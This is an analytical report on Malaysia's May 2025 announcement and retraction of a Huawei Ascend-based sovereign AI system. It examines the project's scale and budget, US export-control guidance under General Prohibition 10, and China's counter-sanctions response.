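# Malaysia's announcement and retraction of a Huawei-powered sovereign AI system, May 2025

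## What the deputy minister announced on 19 May 2025

On 19 May 2025 Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, launched the "Strategic Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure". She said Malaysia would be the first country outside China to run Huawei's Ascend AI chips at national scale, with 3,000 in place by 2026. Six days earlier the US Commerce Department had warned that using Ascend chips could break US export law. The day after the launch, Teo's office withdrew her remarks about Huawei.

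### Ascend chips and sovereign AI

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor for the calculations that train and run AI models. Malaysian officials and newspapers usually call it a "GPU" (graphics processing unit) because AI chips developed from graphics chips. Nvidia, an American company, leads the market. According to the research group Epoch AI, Nvidia's Blackwell chip joins two large computing dies and eight stacks of fast memory in one package. A server holds several accelerators, often eight, and a data centre holds many servers.

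Ascend is the accelerator line of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and electronics company under US sanctions since 2019. According to Bloomberg's report on the launch, published by Free Malaysia Today as *Malaysia downplays Huawei deal as US aims to curb China AI power* (2025), Ascend chips were used almost entirely in China, by firms that could not legally buy Nvidia's best products. Industry experts still thought the chips quite capable, particularly for running AI services, and the Chinese start-up DeepSeek reportedly used them for that purpose (Lim, 2025, *The U.S. is targeting Huawei's AI chips*). An installation abroad would therefore have been worth more to Huawei than the sale itself, as a sign that Ascend could win customers who had a choice.

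"Sovereign AI" is a looser term. Sara Loo of the ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute, a research centre in Singapore, takes it to mean a country's ability to shape its AI with its own resources and to keep control of the data and infrastructure. Policymakers and start-ups in Malaysia told Loo for *Unpacking Sovereign AI* that it depends on local data, infrastructure and talent. By that definition, a system with imported processors can be sovereign as long as the machines are in Malaysia and Malaysians run them. Teo used "sovereign" in much the same way.

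### What Malaysia had at stake with each side

American companies were investing heavily in Malaysian data centres. BenarNews' *Malaysia could lose Western investments over project with Chinese firm*, from November 2024, reported more than US$20 billion in technology investment over two years from Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle and the German chipmaker Infineon. Oracle was planning large clusters of data centres and wanted high-end Nvidia chips for them. But the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, among other restrictions, barred the big American cloud companies from placing more than 7% of their global capacity in any one country outside a small group of close US partners. The research firm SemiAnalysis expected Oracle to exceed that limit in Malaysia.

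By May 2025 the Trump administration was dropping the rule, but according to the Bloomberg article in Free Malaysia Today, it was also drafting controls on countries, including Malaysia, that it suspected of letting American chips through to China. In March the trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, had told the Financial Times that Washington wanted Malaysia to monitor every incoming shipment of Nvidia chips. According to Fortune, the worry was that servers bound for a Malaysian data centre might "suddenly move to another ship". Zafrul and the digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, set up a task force to tighten the rules for data centres. Singapore had charged three men with fraud over server deals worth about US$390 million, and Malaysian officials were looking into their country's part in the case.

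China had been Malaysia's biggest trading partner since 2009, and Huawei already had a foothold in the country's networks. In November 2024 the government chose U Mobile, Huawei's local partner, to build the second national 5G network, despite a May 2023 letter in which the US and European Union cautioned against Huawei's involvement. Also in November 2024, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told Xi Jinping that bringing in Chinese 5G technology was Malaysian policy. Analysts told BenarNews that Western investors might be deterred. Ong Kian Ming, a former deputy trade minister, thought the damage could be avoided if the award was open and transparent.

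Malaysia had bought from Huawei over American objections before. AI chips were more sensitive than 5G, though, because the data centres that American firms wanted to build in Malaysia depended on processors whose export the US government controlled.

### The project, layer by layer

The launch materials described a "full stack", meaning all the layers of an AI system supplied together, from chips to applications. According to Developing Telecoms' *Malaysia launches sovereign AI stack with DeepSeek and Huawei GPUs*, the initial system ran on a single AlterMatic DT250 server with eight Ascend chips, though nobody specified which Ascend model. The server supposedly performed 20% better than "industry peers" and used 30% less energy, but these claims can't be checked because no rival or benchmark was named.

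Skyvast Cloud, part of the Malaysian company Skyvast, ran a cloud service on this server with an open-source large language model from DeepSeek. Anyone could download such a model and run it without sending data back to DeepSeek, which suited the case for sovereignty. Because others could already have done so, the claim of a first deployment outside China makes sense only for deployment on a national scale. Skyvast planned to sell finished AI tools ("AI-as-a-service") and to rent out processor time for customers' own work ("GPU-as-a-service"). *Malaysia Launches Region's First Sovereign Full-Stack AI Infrastructure* (2025), a report by the national news agency Bernama, lists five early adopters: the Prime Minister's Office, Teo's own ministry, Universiti Teknologi Malaysia, the Selangor state investment company PNSB, and Cyberview, a developer of the technology township of Cyberjaya.

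Skyvast was a private company with no government ownership, as Developing Telecoms' *Malaysia ministry backtracks on use of Huawei GPUs in sovereign AI stack* notes. Its partner Leadyo was a Chinese chip-testing firm, according to TrendForce's *Malaysia Unveils Region's First Full-Stack AI Infrastructure, Reportedly Powered by Huawei's Ascend*. TechNave's *Malaysia launches first national AI infrastructure* lists Leadyo, apparently by mistake, as a local developer and calls Huawei the main technology partner. Huawei said after the launch that it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia, so it is unclear who supplied the eight in the server.

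Huawei's tie to the project was nevertheless on record. On 10 April 2025, Huawei's Malaysian subsidiary and Skyvast Cloud exchanged a memorandum of understanding, one of six between Chinese and Malaysian companies and universities that day, before Gobind and the governor of China's Guangxi region. Malaysia's Digital Ministry announced it in *Malaysia-China Groups Synergise To Advance Digital Technologies* (2025). The two companies were to create a sovereign AI cloud with Huawei's Ascend chips, Kunpeng servers, and cloud and networking products. Skyvast would find the customers, first in Malaysia and then across Southeast Asia. Huawei's own press release, which News Hub Asia carried as *Huawei Malaysia forms AI collaborations with local players*, dates the signing to 11 April and adds that this would be Ascend's "first deployment outside the China market". Huawei thus claimed a world first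 more than five weeks before Teo did so in public. Neither release gives a quantity, price or delivery date.

Two further parts of the launch had to do with data and land. The Malaysia-China Trusted Data Zone was to link Cyberjaya with the Lin-gang free-trade area in Shanghai, with Skyvast Data as operator at one end and Shanghai International Data Port at the other. In the northern state of Perlis, Skyvast's group and a state government body planned a 600-acre technology park off the national grid, with a 1.6-gigawatt solar plant, batteries and a gas turbine plant. MIDA's *Bandar Teknologi Maju Perlis set to drive digital economy growth* (2025) gives the investment that the state hoped for as RM49 billion. Most of this lay in the future on the day of the launch:

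| Part | State on 19 May 2025 |
|---|---|
| One DT250 server with eight accelerators | Launched |
| DeepSeek model on Skyvast's cloud | Launched, with five early adopters |
| 3,000 accelerators | Roadmap to 2026 from Skyvast and Leadyo |
| Trusted Data Zone, Cyberjaya to Shanghai | Launched; Skyvast had identified data-centre clusters |
| Trusted Data Zone, Perlis to Shanghai | In design |
| Perlis technology park | About two years from completion |

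According to The Vibes' *Malaysia launches strategic AI infrastructure with global ambition* (2025), Teo described the Perlis data centre as the largest of its kind in the region. Skyvast Data's chief executive, Lim Chee Siong, told reporters at the same event that the park would need two more years.

The word "Ascend" has since become harder to find in the coverage. A copy of the Vibes article on the news aggregator Newswav has a paragraph on Ascend servers and 3,000 chips that is missing from The Vibes' own site. Bernama's page, time-stamped the afternoon of 20 May, has a blank space before "chips and servers" in the sentence about the first deployment outside China. That evening, *Malaysia Launches First Full-Stack AI Infrastructure In The Region* (Chee, 2025), which drew on Bernama's report, called the chips "unspecified". *Malaysia caught in crosshairs of US*, by the journalist Jan Yong,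 preserves the text of an article drafted from Bernama's earlier wording, which identifies the servers as Huawei's. In that text, Leadyo's chief executive, Zhang Yifeng, says that "even Huawei" had picked Malaysia as the first country for the technology. Bernama's page now has him speaking of "companies like Leadyo Systems" instead. Together with the prepared remarks that Bloomberg reviewed, these earlier versions leave little doubt that Teo named Huawei.

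### The money and the figure of 3,000

Reports disagree on whether the announced figure of 3,000 referred to chips or servers. Bernama reported 3,000 "advanced GPUs" and The Vibes 3,000 chips. Bloomberg, drawing on the prepared remarks, reported 3,000 "units" of Huawei's "primary AI offering", which could mean either. Gao and Hsiao, in *Malaysia retracts Huawei AI server deployment claim*, reported 3,000 servers. If each server held eight chips, as the DT250 does, 3,000 servers would hold 24,000 chips, eight times the number Bernama and The Vibes reported.

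The budget helps to decide between them. CRN Asia's *Skyvast's US$160 million AI infrastructure project draws govt clarification* reports US$100 million for cloud infrastructure and the data zone, and another US$60 million for GPUs. The rollout was to grow from 500 units "this year" to 2,000 "in 2025" and 3,000 by the end of 2026. The article appeared after the launch, so "this year" should also mean 2025. One of the dates is therefore wrong, and the timing of the middle step is uncertain. CRN Asia presents the US$60 million as covering the whole rollout. There is a slight chance that it covered only the first phase, and the table allows for that.

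| | If 3,000 chips | If 3,000 servers |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators in total | 3,000 | 24,000 |
| Eight-chip servers | 375 | 3,000 |
| US$60m for the whole rollout, per chip | US$20,000 | US$2,500 |
| US$60m for the first 500 units only, per chip | US$120,000 | US$15,000 |
| All US$160m for the whole rollout, per chip | about US$53,000 | about US$6,700 |

At US$2,500 a chip, a complete eight-chip server would have to cost no more than US$20,000, which is very little for such a machine. Reuters' *GMI Cloud to build $500 million AI data centre in Taiwan* (2025) offers a rough comparison with a private project, a US$500 million centre that was to house about 7,000 of Nvidia's newer chips. That is about US$71,000 per chip for the whole facility, so the fair comparison is with the last row of the table. Skyvast's project comes to about three quarters of the Taiwanese figure on the chip reading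 and less than a tenth on the server reading. Ascend chips may well have been much cheaper than Nvidia's, but a discount that large is hard to believe.

The figure of 3,000 could refer to servers if the US$60 million bought only the first 500, at US$15,000 a chip. At that price, all 3,000 servers would have cost US$360 million, more than twice the project's total reported budget, so the figure much more likely refers to chips.

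That is a modest number. The Taiwanese centre alone would have more than twice as many, and in the week before Teo's speech the Trump administration had announced deals to ship tens of thousands of advanced American chips, and possibly more than a million, to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. The system Teo switched on amounted to one of the 375 planned servers.

### A company's project in national language

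Teo argued for the project on the grounds that Malaysia had the ambition and the talent but relied on foreign infrastructure and had too little computing power. Without decisive action, she said, Malaysians would be left "running on infrastructure governed by others, under laws written by others". At the press conference she said "the data will be stored in Malaysia, it will be managed by Malaysians". Malaysians would also develop the AI agents, the programs that carry out tasks for users.

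The argument holds up reasonably well on privacy and jurisdiction, because data on a server in Cyberjaya falls under Malaysian law in a way that data on a server abroad does not. It is weaker on dependence, since both the processors and the model were Chinese and Malaysia would have to rely on a foreign supplier for every later generation of chips. The data zone also fits poorly with the argument. Bernama gives its purpose as "seamless cross-border AI development" with Shanghai, without saying which data could cross the border.

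She also made a business venture sound like state policy. According to The Vibes, she called the launch "a national declaration" and a "policy breakthrough", and the infrastructure "a strategic national asset". She described building local infrastructure as "a core mandate of the Ministry of Communications", and said that "Malaysia", rather than Skyvast, was "honoured to co-develop" a model of AI governance with China. Bernama reported that Skyvast and Leadyo had announced the roadmap for the 3,000 chips, but according to the prepared remarks, Malaysia would deploy them.

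Foreign readers had good reason to think this was a government programme, because the Prime Minister's Office was on the list of users. Developing Telecoms wrote that the Communications Ministry had launched the system. Yet the speech, as reported, mentioned no public contract or public money, and two days later *AI-Powered Government Infrastructure Must Go Through Appropriate Due Diligence* (2025), from the trade ministry (MITI), described the venture as "privately driven". When Malaysia was considering Huawei chips for a project of its own in September 2026, Semafor's *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips despite US warnings* (2026) still reported that this would be the first known case of a foreign government preferring Chinese accelerators to American ones.

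## How US export law reaches Huawei chips used outside the United States

The United States claims authority over Huawei chips, even when a Malaysian company buys them and runs them in Malaysia, because of the American technology behind them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency in charge of export controls, made that claim on 13 May 2025 in a three-page document, *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)*, which made Huawei's chips riskier to buy. On the same day, BIS made American chips easier to get by announcing the end of the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited how many Malaysia could buy.

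### From the factory to the buyer

BIS enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover American goods and some foreign ones. Under the "foreign direct product" rule, an advanced chip made in a foreign factory is subject to the EAR if either the chip or the factory's main equipment is the direct product of certain American software or technology. BIS considers it likely that advanced Chinese AI chips meet one or both of these tests.

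Transferring items subject to the EAR can require a US licence even within China. According to BIS, the chip's designer probably needed a licence to send the design files to the factory, and the factory probably needed another to send back the finished chips. Huawei's involvement may have added a further requirement, because the company has been on the Entity List since 2019. This is BIS's register of foreign parties for whom suppliers of listed items need a licence. If nobody obtained these licences, the chip was produced in violation of the EAR.

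General Prohibition 10 (GP10) bars anyone from buying, selling, financing, transporting, storing, using or servicing an item subject to the EAR while knowing that a violation has occurred, or is about to occur, in connection with it. A buyer can break this rule without having taken part in the original violation. A parallel offence in BIS's regulations also covers negotiating such a deal. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) explains that the missing licence "taints" the chip, so any later use, sale or repair is also a violation.

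Peter Lichtenbaum, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, explains in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* (2025) that "knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness of a high probability. BIS gave the whole industry that awareness by publishing its view that a violation was highly probable. Before then, most buyers could have claimed to know nothing about a chip's history. The law firm Freshfields compares the guidance to an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a single company that it needs a licence.

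BIS had used GP10 this way before. Until 2022 it mostly applied GP10 to companies that had reported their own illegal exports and wanted permission to keep handling the goods. After Russia invaded Ukraine, BIS published a list of aircraft that had apparently flown into Russia or Belarus in breach of US controls. Any company that serviced a listed aircraft was then liable, and BIS considered the planes effectively grounded for international flights. Chips are harder to police this way because a server can stay in a locked room for its whole working life, whereas an aircraft has a registration number and has to land at airports.

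### Which chips, and what exceptions

BIS named Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D as examples of chips that it presumes were made in violation of US export controls. The presumption covers any chip that meets the technical threshold in entry 3A090 of the US control list and comes from a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

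The threshold depends mainly on "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores 4,800. "Performance density" is that score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the text of the AI Diffusion Rule, gives the limits:

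| Class | Total processing performance | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

BIS promised not to pursue anyone who obtains a chip solely to analyse or evaluate it, for example by destructive testing. The exception covers tests of what an individual chip can do, so a company that sells computing time could not rely on it. Anyone buying for another purpose should ask the supplier to confirm that BIS authorised both the transfer of the production technology to the factory and the transfer of the finished chip back. Crowell & Moring's lawyers think the presumption would be hard to overcome in practice. They add that none of the usual licence exceptions apply, because GP10 requires a separate waiver.

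### Skyvast's eight chips

To punish Skyvast for the server launched on 19 May, BIS would have to make out each link in the chain:

| What BIS would have to show | The position with Skyvast |
|---|---|
| The chips meet the 3A090 threshold | Likely, but nobody specified the Ascend model |
| American technology went into their design or manufacture | BIS presumes so |
| A required licence was missing | BIS can check its own files |
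| Skyvast bought, used or otherwise dealt in them | It announced a cloud service that ran on them |
| Skyvast knew of the violation or of its high probability | Hard to deny after 13 May 2025 |

Skyvast might have had a defence for buying the chips. The server was running six days after the guidance came out, so the company may well have acquired them before the guidance, when it could more plausibly claim ignorance. That would not excuse using them afterwards.

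The risk extended beyond Skyvast, because GP10 also applies to whoever sold the chips, any bank that financed the purchase, any data centre that housed the server and any firm that maintained it. Freshfields' lawyers also mention software developers, logistics companies and universities. It is less certain whether the early adopters, including the Prime Minister's Office, would have been "using" the chips by renting time on them, since BIS did not address cloud customers in the guidance.

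BIS officials have read the prohibition broadly. According to Lichtenbaum, they told industry groups that most activities connected with such a chip would raise a GP10 issue. Under their reading, an exporter would be liable for supplying any part that someone else then built into a server with an Ascend chip, and a software company would be liable for an update that supported the chip. He finds the legal basis for this unclear, because a firm that supplies another part of the server is arguably neither using nor servicing the chip. He would like BIS to set out its interpretation and reasoning in an official document.

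These doubts concern the breadth of GP10 more than its use against foreigners. Crowell & Moring's lawyers accept that the restrictions apply to non-Americans anywhere, but they point out that the only link to the United States is the "asserted" application of the foreign direct product rule. A Malaysian defendant could therefore contest whether American technology went into its chips. The bigger obstacle is practical, because BIS has no power of its own to search a data centre in Malaysia or arrest its manager.

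BIS's *Penalties* page lists up to 20 years in prison and a US$1 million fine for each criminal violation. The maximum administrative penalty in 2025 was US$374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. At the US$20,000 a chip that Skyvast's reported budget implies, eight chips would cost US$160,000. Twice that is US$320,000, so the maximum for one violation would have been US$374,474. If BIS had treated the whole planned US$60 million purchase as one transaction, the maximum would have been US$120 million.

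A Malaysian firm without American assets might never pay such a fine, but losing American suppliers would be harder to avoid. BIS can deny a violator its export privileges, which bars it from transactions subject to the EAR. BIS can also put a foreign company on the Entity List for acting against US security or foreign policy interests, even if the company has broken no US law. The law firm Miller & Chevalier warns in its *Trade Compliance Flash* that foreign users of Huawei's chips, especially those training AI models, risk being put on the list or refused export licences.

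Nvidia's chips fall under the EAR wherever they are made, so a listed company could not avoid the restrictions by buying them from a dealer in another country. Skyvast's chips and model were Chinese, so a listing would at first have hurt it less than a data-centre operator with American tenants. But it would have made its group's plans for a large technology park much harder to carry out.

### The change of wording

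BIS's first press release about the guidance was blunter than the guidance itself. Bloomberg Law's *US Warns That Using Huawei AI Chip 'Anywhere' Breaks Its Rules* (2025), published the same day, quoted the release as stating that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violates US export controls. BIS soon revised the release. In the new version, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS was only "alerting industry to the risks" of using advanced Chinese chips, including specific Ascend models. The law firm Akin Gump added a note about the updated release to *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) on 16 May, so the new wording was probably in place three days before Malaysia's launch.

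The change to the press release did not affect the law. A press release creates no obligations, and BIS left GP10, the foreign direct product rule and the guidance document as they were. The guidance was BIS's opinion on how an existing prohibition applied and added no new one, though publishing it made it legally harder to plead ignorance. BIS still addressed the guidance to "all persons and companies in the United States and abroad".

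The softer wording was also more accurate. "Violates" implied that BIS had already ruled on every Ascend chip in the world, when it had only a presumption that an owner could try to rebut. The new sentence was broader in one respect, because it covered advanced chips from other Chinese companies as well as Huawei's. The rewording did not give anyone in Malaysia permission to use the chips.

### China's counter-threat

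China's commerce ministry objected at once. On 15 May, a spokesperson accused the US of "unilateral bullying" and urged it to correct its practices, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Urges BIS to Rescind Guidance Outlining Restrictions on Huawei Ascend Chips*. On 19 May, the day of the Malaysian launch, the ministry said the rewording had not changed the substance, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025). The Chinese government also accused Washington of undermining the trade talks the two countries had just held in Geneva, according to The Japan Times.

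Two days later a ministry spokesperson warned that anyone "implementing or assisting in the enforcement" of the US restrictions would risk breaking Chinese law, including the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, and would bear legal liability (Wang, 2025, *China urges US to rectify restrictions on advanced Chinese chips*). Geopolitechs' *China Invokes its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Chip War* explains how that law could apply. Article 12 forbids anyone to carry out discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese citizens or organisations. The authorities can summon a company and order it to change its conduct, and the injured party can sue for damages in a Chinese court. In principle, Huawei could therefore sue a customer that cancelled an order because of the guidance.

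The Chinese law does not define "implementing or assisting". Geopolitechs asks whether it might cover a company that merely carries out due diligence because of the US guidance. If so, a buyer that asked Huawei for proof of US licences, as BIS recommends, might already have broken the law. A buyer dropping Huawei would have been safest giving no reason or a commercial one.

The Chinese threat was nonetheless the weaker of the two for most Malaysian firms. Geopolitechs identifies only one enforced case under Article 12, in which a European client had withheld nearly 100 million yuan from a Chinese builder under US sanctions. After the builder sued, the client obtained a US licence and paid. An Article 12 judgment matters to a company with assets or business in China. Skyvast stood to gain such business through the data zone it was planning with Shanghai.

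Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026) describes two Chinese orders against cooperating with foreign authorities, each the first of its kind, from May 2026. The commerce ministry forbade Chinese parties, including the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies, to comply with US sanctions on five oil refineries. The justice ministry then prohibited cooperation with an EU investigation of the security-equipment maker Nuctech, under an April 2026 regulation that arguably applies to people outside China. Neither order concerned chips, but China could use the same powers against a company that refuses Huawei chips.

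### The AI Diffusion Rule and the case for selling American chips

Companies were to comply with the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule from 15 May 2025. It left buyers in 18 close partner countries nearly free to import advanced American chips and kept the strict controls on China. Malaysia fell into the large group in between, where the limits depended on the buyer:

| Buyer in Malaysia | Limit |
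|---|---|
| Small buyer, without a licence | 26.9 million points of processing performance a year |
| Buyers with ordinary licences | 790 million points for the whole country, 2025 to 2027 |
| Approved national data-centre company | Own allowance in each country, rising to 5.06 billion points in 2027 |
| Approved American cloud company | 7% of its total AI computing power |

The law firm Perkins Coie, in *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, equates the national limit of 790 million points with roughly 50,000 high-end chips. The Malaysian government could have doubled that limit by giving the US government security assurances. The 7% limit mattered more to big data-centre projects such as Oracle's. An American company with a million identical chips could have placed at most 70,000 of them in Malaysia, and at most 250,000 in all countries outside the partner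 group combined.

BIS's announcement of 13 May removed the prospect of these limits. According to Miller & Chevalier, controls reverted to those of December 2024, which permitted sales to many destinations but strictly controlled those to China. That day BIS also issued guidance on how exporters should identify chips bound for China, and warned that data centres abroad might need licences if they used American chips to train models for Chinese companies. Malaysian operators would have easier access to American chips, but could expect more questions about their customers.

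In the announcement, BIS said the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, wanted to share American AI technology with "trusted foreign countries" and keep it from adversaries. Jon Peddie Research's *Just Say No to Huawei Ascend* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, welcomed the withdrawal and warned that over-restriction helps competitors such as Huawei. The reasoning is that a country that cannot get enough American chips will buy Chinese ones. Huawei then earns money for its next generation of chips, and local engineers write software for Ascend, which makes it harder to switch back.

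Skyvast's case gives this argument only limited support. The company signed its memorandum with Huawei in April 2025, when the Diffusion Rule was still due to take effect, so the coming limits may have made Huawei more attractive, but they would hardly have forced Skyvast to choose it. By Perkins Coie's conversion, the allowance for small buyers came to about 1,700 high-end chips a year, or 3,400 over 2025 and 2026. Skyvast planned 3,000, and could have bought that many American chips without a licence if it ordered directly from an exporter rather than through a distributor. Price, Chinese partners or the wish to be independent of Washington would explain its choice better than the limits do. The argument is stronger for projects with tens of thousands of chips.

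Both administrations worried that selling more American chips abroad could also help Chinese companies get them. In the Diffusion Rule, BIS cited reports that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips. The Trump administration still wanted to sell American technology, and in November 2026 BIS (2026) described the US as "committed to promoting the global adoption of American technology". But the rule BIS announced that month introduced a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Malaysia, with an exemption for American companies.

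### The guidance up to December 2026

For eighteen months the Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations but was not enforced. On 12 May 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, found that BIS's announcement of non-enforcement was itself a "rule", which could not formally take effect until BIS submitted it to Congress. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) expected the finding to have little practical effect, because the office cannot make BIS enforce anything. BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026 through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), confirming that it had never enforced the rule.

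BIS kept some parts of the Diffusion Rule, including one directly relevant to Huawei. Before 2025, the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips applied mainly to shipments to China and other restricted countries, which did not include Malaysia. The Diffusion Rule extended it to every destination. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS has kept this worldwide scope. The wider scope strengthens the US claim that an Ascend chip is still subject to the EAR after it leaves China for Malaysia.

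The GP10 guidance appears to stand as BIS issued it. No amendment or replacement had come to light by early December 2026, nor had any case in which BIS punished someone for using an Ascend chip. BIS published further chip guidance on 31 May 2026, but Greenberg Traurig's *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits* describes it as covering a different subject, the licences needed to export advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies outside China. Nobody has yet tested in court whether GP10 can reach a foreign buyer of Huawei's chips, so a Malaysian company that buys them cannot be sure how far BIS would go.

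## The retraction and the explanations for it

Teo Nie Ching's office withdrew her remarks about Huawei on 20 May 2025, little more than a day after she made them. It gave no reason, and no public explanation from her has surfaced since. Huawei and the trade ministry, MITI, then issued denials, but neither they nor her office said the project had been cancelled.

### From the speech to the denials

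The Vibes had published a report of the speech by 12:39 pm on Monday 19 May, including Teo's thanks to Skyvast, Huawei and Leadyo for choosing Malaysia as the pilot country. Bloomberg credits a local outlet, Malaysia-China Insight, with reporting the project first. The story soon reached technology sites abroad. In *Malaysia Becomes the First Nation Outside China to Deploy Huawei's Ascend Chips*, Zuhair cited a report by "MCIGroup", apparently Malaysia-China Insight, and wrote that Malaysia might be violating US export controls.

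David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, then responded on X to a news report of Teo's remarks. "As I've been warning, the full Chinese stack is here," he wrote, adding that the administration had rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule "just in time". According to the news site Domino Theory, the post ended, "The American AI stack needs to be unleashed to compete." Sacks was using Malaysia to argue for selling more American chips, and he did not mention violations or penalties in the post.

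On Tuesday 20 May, Bloomberg asked Teo's office for comment, and the office replied that it was retracting her remarks on Huawei. Reports differ on the date. Free Malaysia Today's copy of the Bloomberg story dates both the speech and the reply to "yesterday", and The Vibes' *AI initiative not government endorsed MITI states* dates the Bloomberg article to Monday. But The Star's *Malaysian govt not involved in Skyvast-Huawei AI initiatives, Miti clarifies* dates the reply to 20 May, and Yong wrote that evening that the retraction had come "today".

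Huawei had not commented when Yong's article appeared at 9:04 pm on 20 May. Bloomberg revised its story as replies came in. In the version in the Taipei Times, a Huawei representative said that the company had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia and that the government had bought none. Lim reported the same answer from Huawei in an article published at 7:49 pm Malaysian time on 21 May, so the company probably first gave it in the about 23 hours between Yong's article and Lim's.

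MITI issued its statement on the afternoon of 21 May, and Bernama's report, *Malaysian Govt Not Involved In Skyvast-Huawei AI Initiative* (2025), is timestamped 5:48 pm. Sacks posted again that day, and *Huawei Wants More AI Chip Customers In The Middle East, Southeast Asia* (Law, 2025) reproduces the post. He quoted the line about 3,000 Ascend chips forming "the backbone of Malaysia's national AI grid", which Teo's office had by then withdrawn. He conceded that this was "not a lot of chips" but called it "a harbinger of things to come".

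The order of events on 20 May is only partly known. Lim, Developing Telecoms and Malaysiakini's *Govt backpedals on Huawei AI rollout amid US-China tensions* put Sacks's first post before the retraction. But all three relied on Bloomberg, and the copies of its story in Free Malaysia Today and the Taipei Times give no clock time for either event. Yong's article, published at 9:04 pm in Kuala Lumpur (9:04 am in Washington), already mentions both the retraction and the White House's interest, so Sacks had probably posted early that morning, Washington time, or the night before. That fits the order the three outlets give but doesn't prove it. It is also unclear whether Bloomberg contacted Teo's office before or after the post, whether any American official contacted the office privately, and when Huawei's name disappeared from Bernama's report of the launch.

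### What the Malaysian denials left open

Teo's office withdrew only her remarks on Huawei. It did not withdraw her statements about the 3,000 accelerators as such, the DeepSeek model or the data zone with Shanghai, or her description of the launch as "a national declaration". The office did not call the remarks false, and its reply to Bloomberg leaves open whether it retracted them because they were wrong, premature or awkward.

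MITI went further the next day, writing that the initiative was "not developed, endorsed, or coordinated by the Government of Malaysia" and was not part of any agreement between governments. But it also described the initiative as "involving Skyvast Corporation and Huawei Technologies", although another ministry had just retracted what it said about Huawei.

The hardest part of MITI's statement to defend is its claim that the government had not endorsed the project. A deputy minister had launched it two days earlier and praised it on the country's behalf, and the early adopters included her ministry and the Prime Minister's Office. The claim is true only if endorsement means a formal government decision. MITI came close to that definition when it said that AI infrastructure for the public sector would have to pass legal, operational and reputational checks, but it didn't say that anyone would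 now check Skyvast's server.

MITI promised "full compliance" with all "applicable" laws on export controls, which left open the disputed question of whether US law applies to a Chinese chip in a Malaysian data centre. It also promised to comply with "emerging guidance from global regulatory authorities", apparently a reference to the US guidance of 13 May. But it gave special weight to rules based on multilateralism and the World Trade Organization, whereas the United States had issued its guidance alone. The statement ends by asserting Malaysia's "sovereign right" to make its own policy. Readers in Washington could take this as a promise to comply, even though the statement gave readers in Beijing no admission that the US rule was valid.

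### Huawei's denial and the eight chips

Huawei's statement that the government had not bought anything is easy to accept if Skyvast was a private company running a private project. The rest of the statement seems to conflict with what the Communications Ministry said at the launch. According to Developing Telecoms, the ministry said that the first server contained eight Ascend chips.

Both can be true if someone other than Huawei supplied the chips. Huawei could have sold them to a distributor or server builder in China, which then shipped the finished machine to Malaysia. Huawei would then have made no sale "in Malaysia", and the server had its own brand name, AlterMatic. Skyvast's partner Leadyo is the obvious candidate for the middleman, though no report identifies it as the supplier. Huawei could also have lent the chips for a trial. Its April memorandum with Skyvast provided for a deployment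 of Ascend chips, which could have begun before anyone paid.

A third-party supplier or a loan is a more likely explanation than the chips not being Ascends. Bernama called the eight chips in the server only "high-end", but the ministry's account named the make. An invoice or a customs declaration for the server would show which explanation is correct. GP10 would apply whoever sold the chips, so the route would make little difference to the US authorities.

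### Why Teo's office backed down

Some Trump officials took Malaysia's haste to distance itself from Huawei as evidence that the US guidance was an effective deterrent, according to a September 2026 Bloomberg report published in Deccan Chronicle as *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning*. MITI's reference to emerging guidance gives this view some support, as does the timing, since the guidance was a week old when the office retracted the announcement. Bloomberg also reported that the US "privately lambasted" Malaysia in 2025.

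But the guidance had been public for six days when Teo gave her speech, and it did not deter her. The law did not change between 19 and 20 May, but Washington and Bloomberg were now paying attention. The guidance also concerned the use of chips, whereas Malaysia retracted a statement, and no official said that Skyvast had switched off the server or would order other chips. Bloomberg doesn't say whether the private reprimand came before or after the retraction. It could have caused the retraction only if it came first; otherwise, the officials were attributing to their own policy a decision that Malaysia had already made. The government was also evaluating the Ascend 910C for a project of its own in September 2026, so any deterrent effect is unlikely to have lasted.

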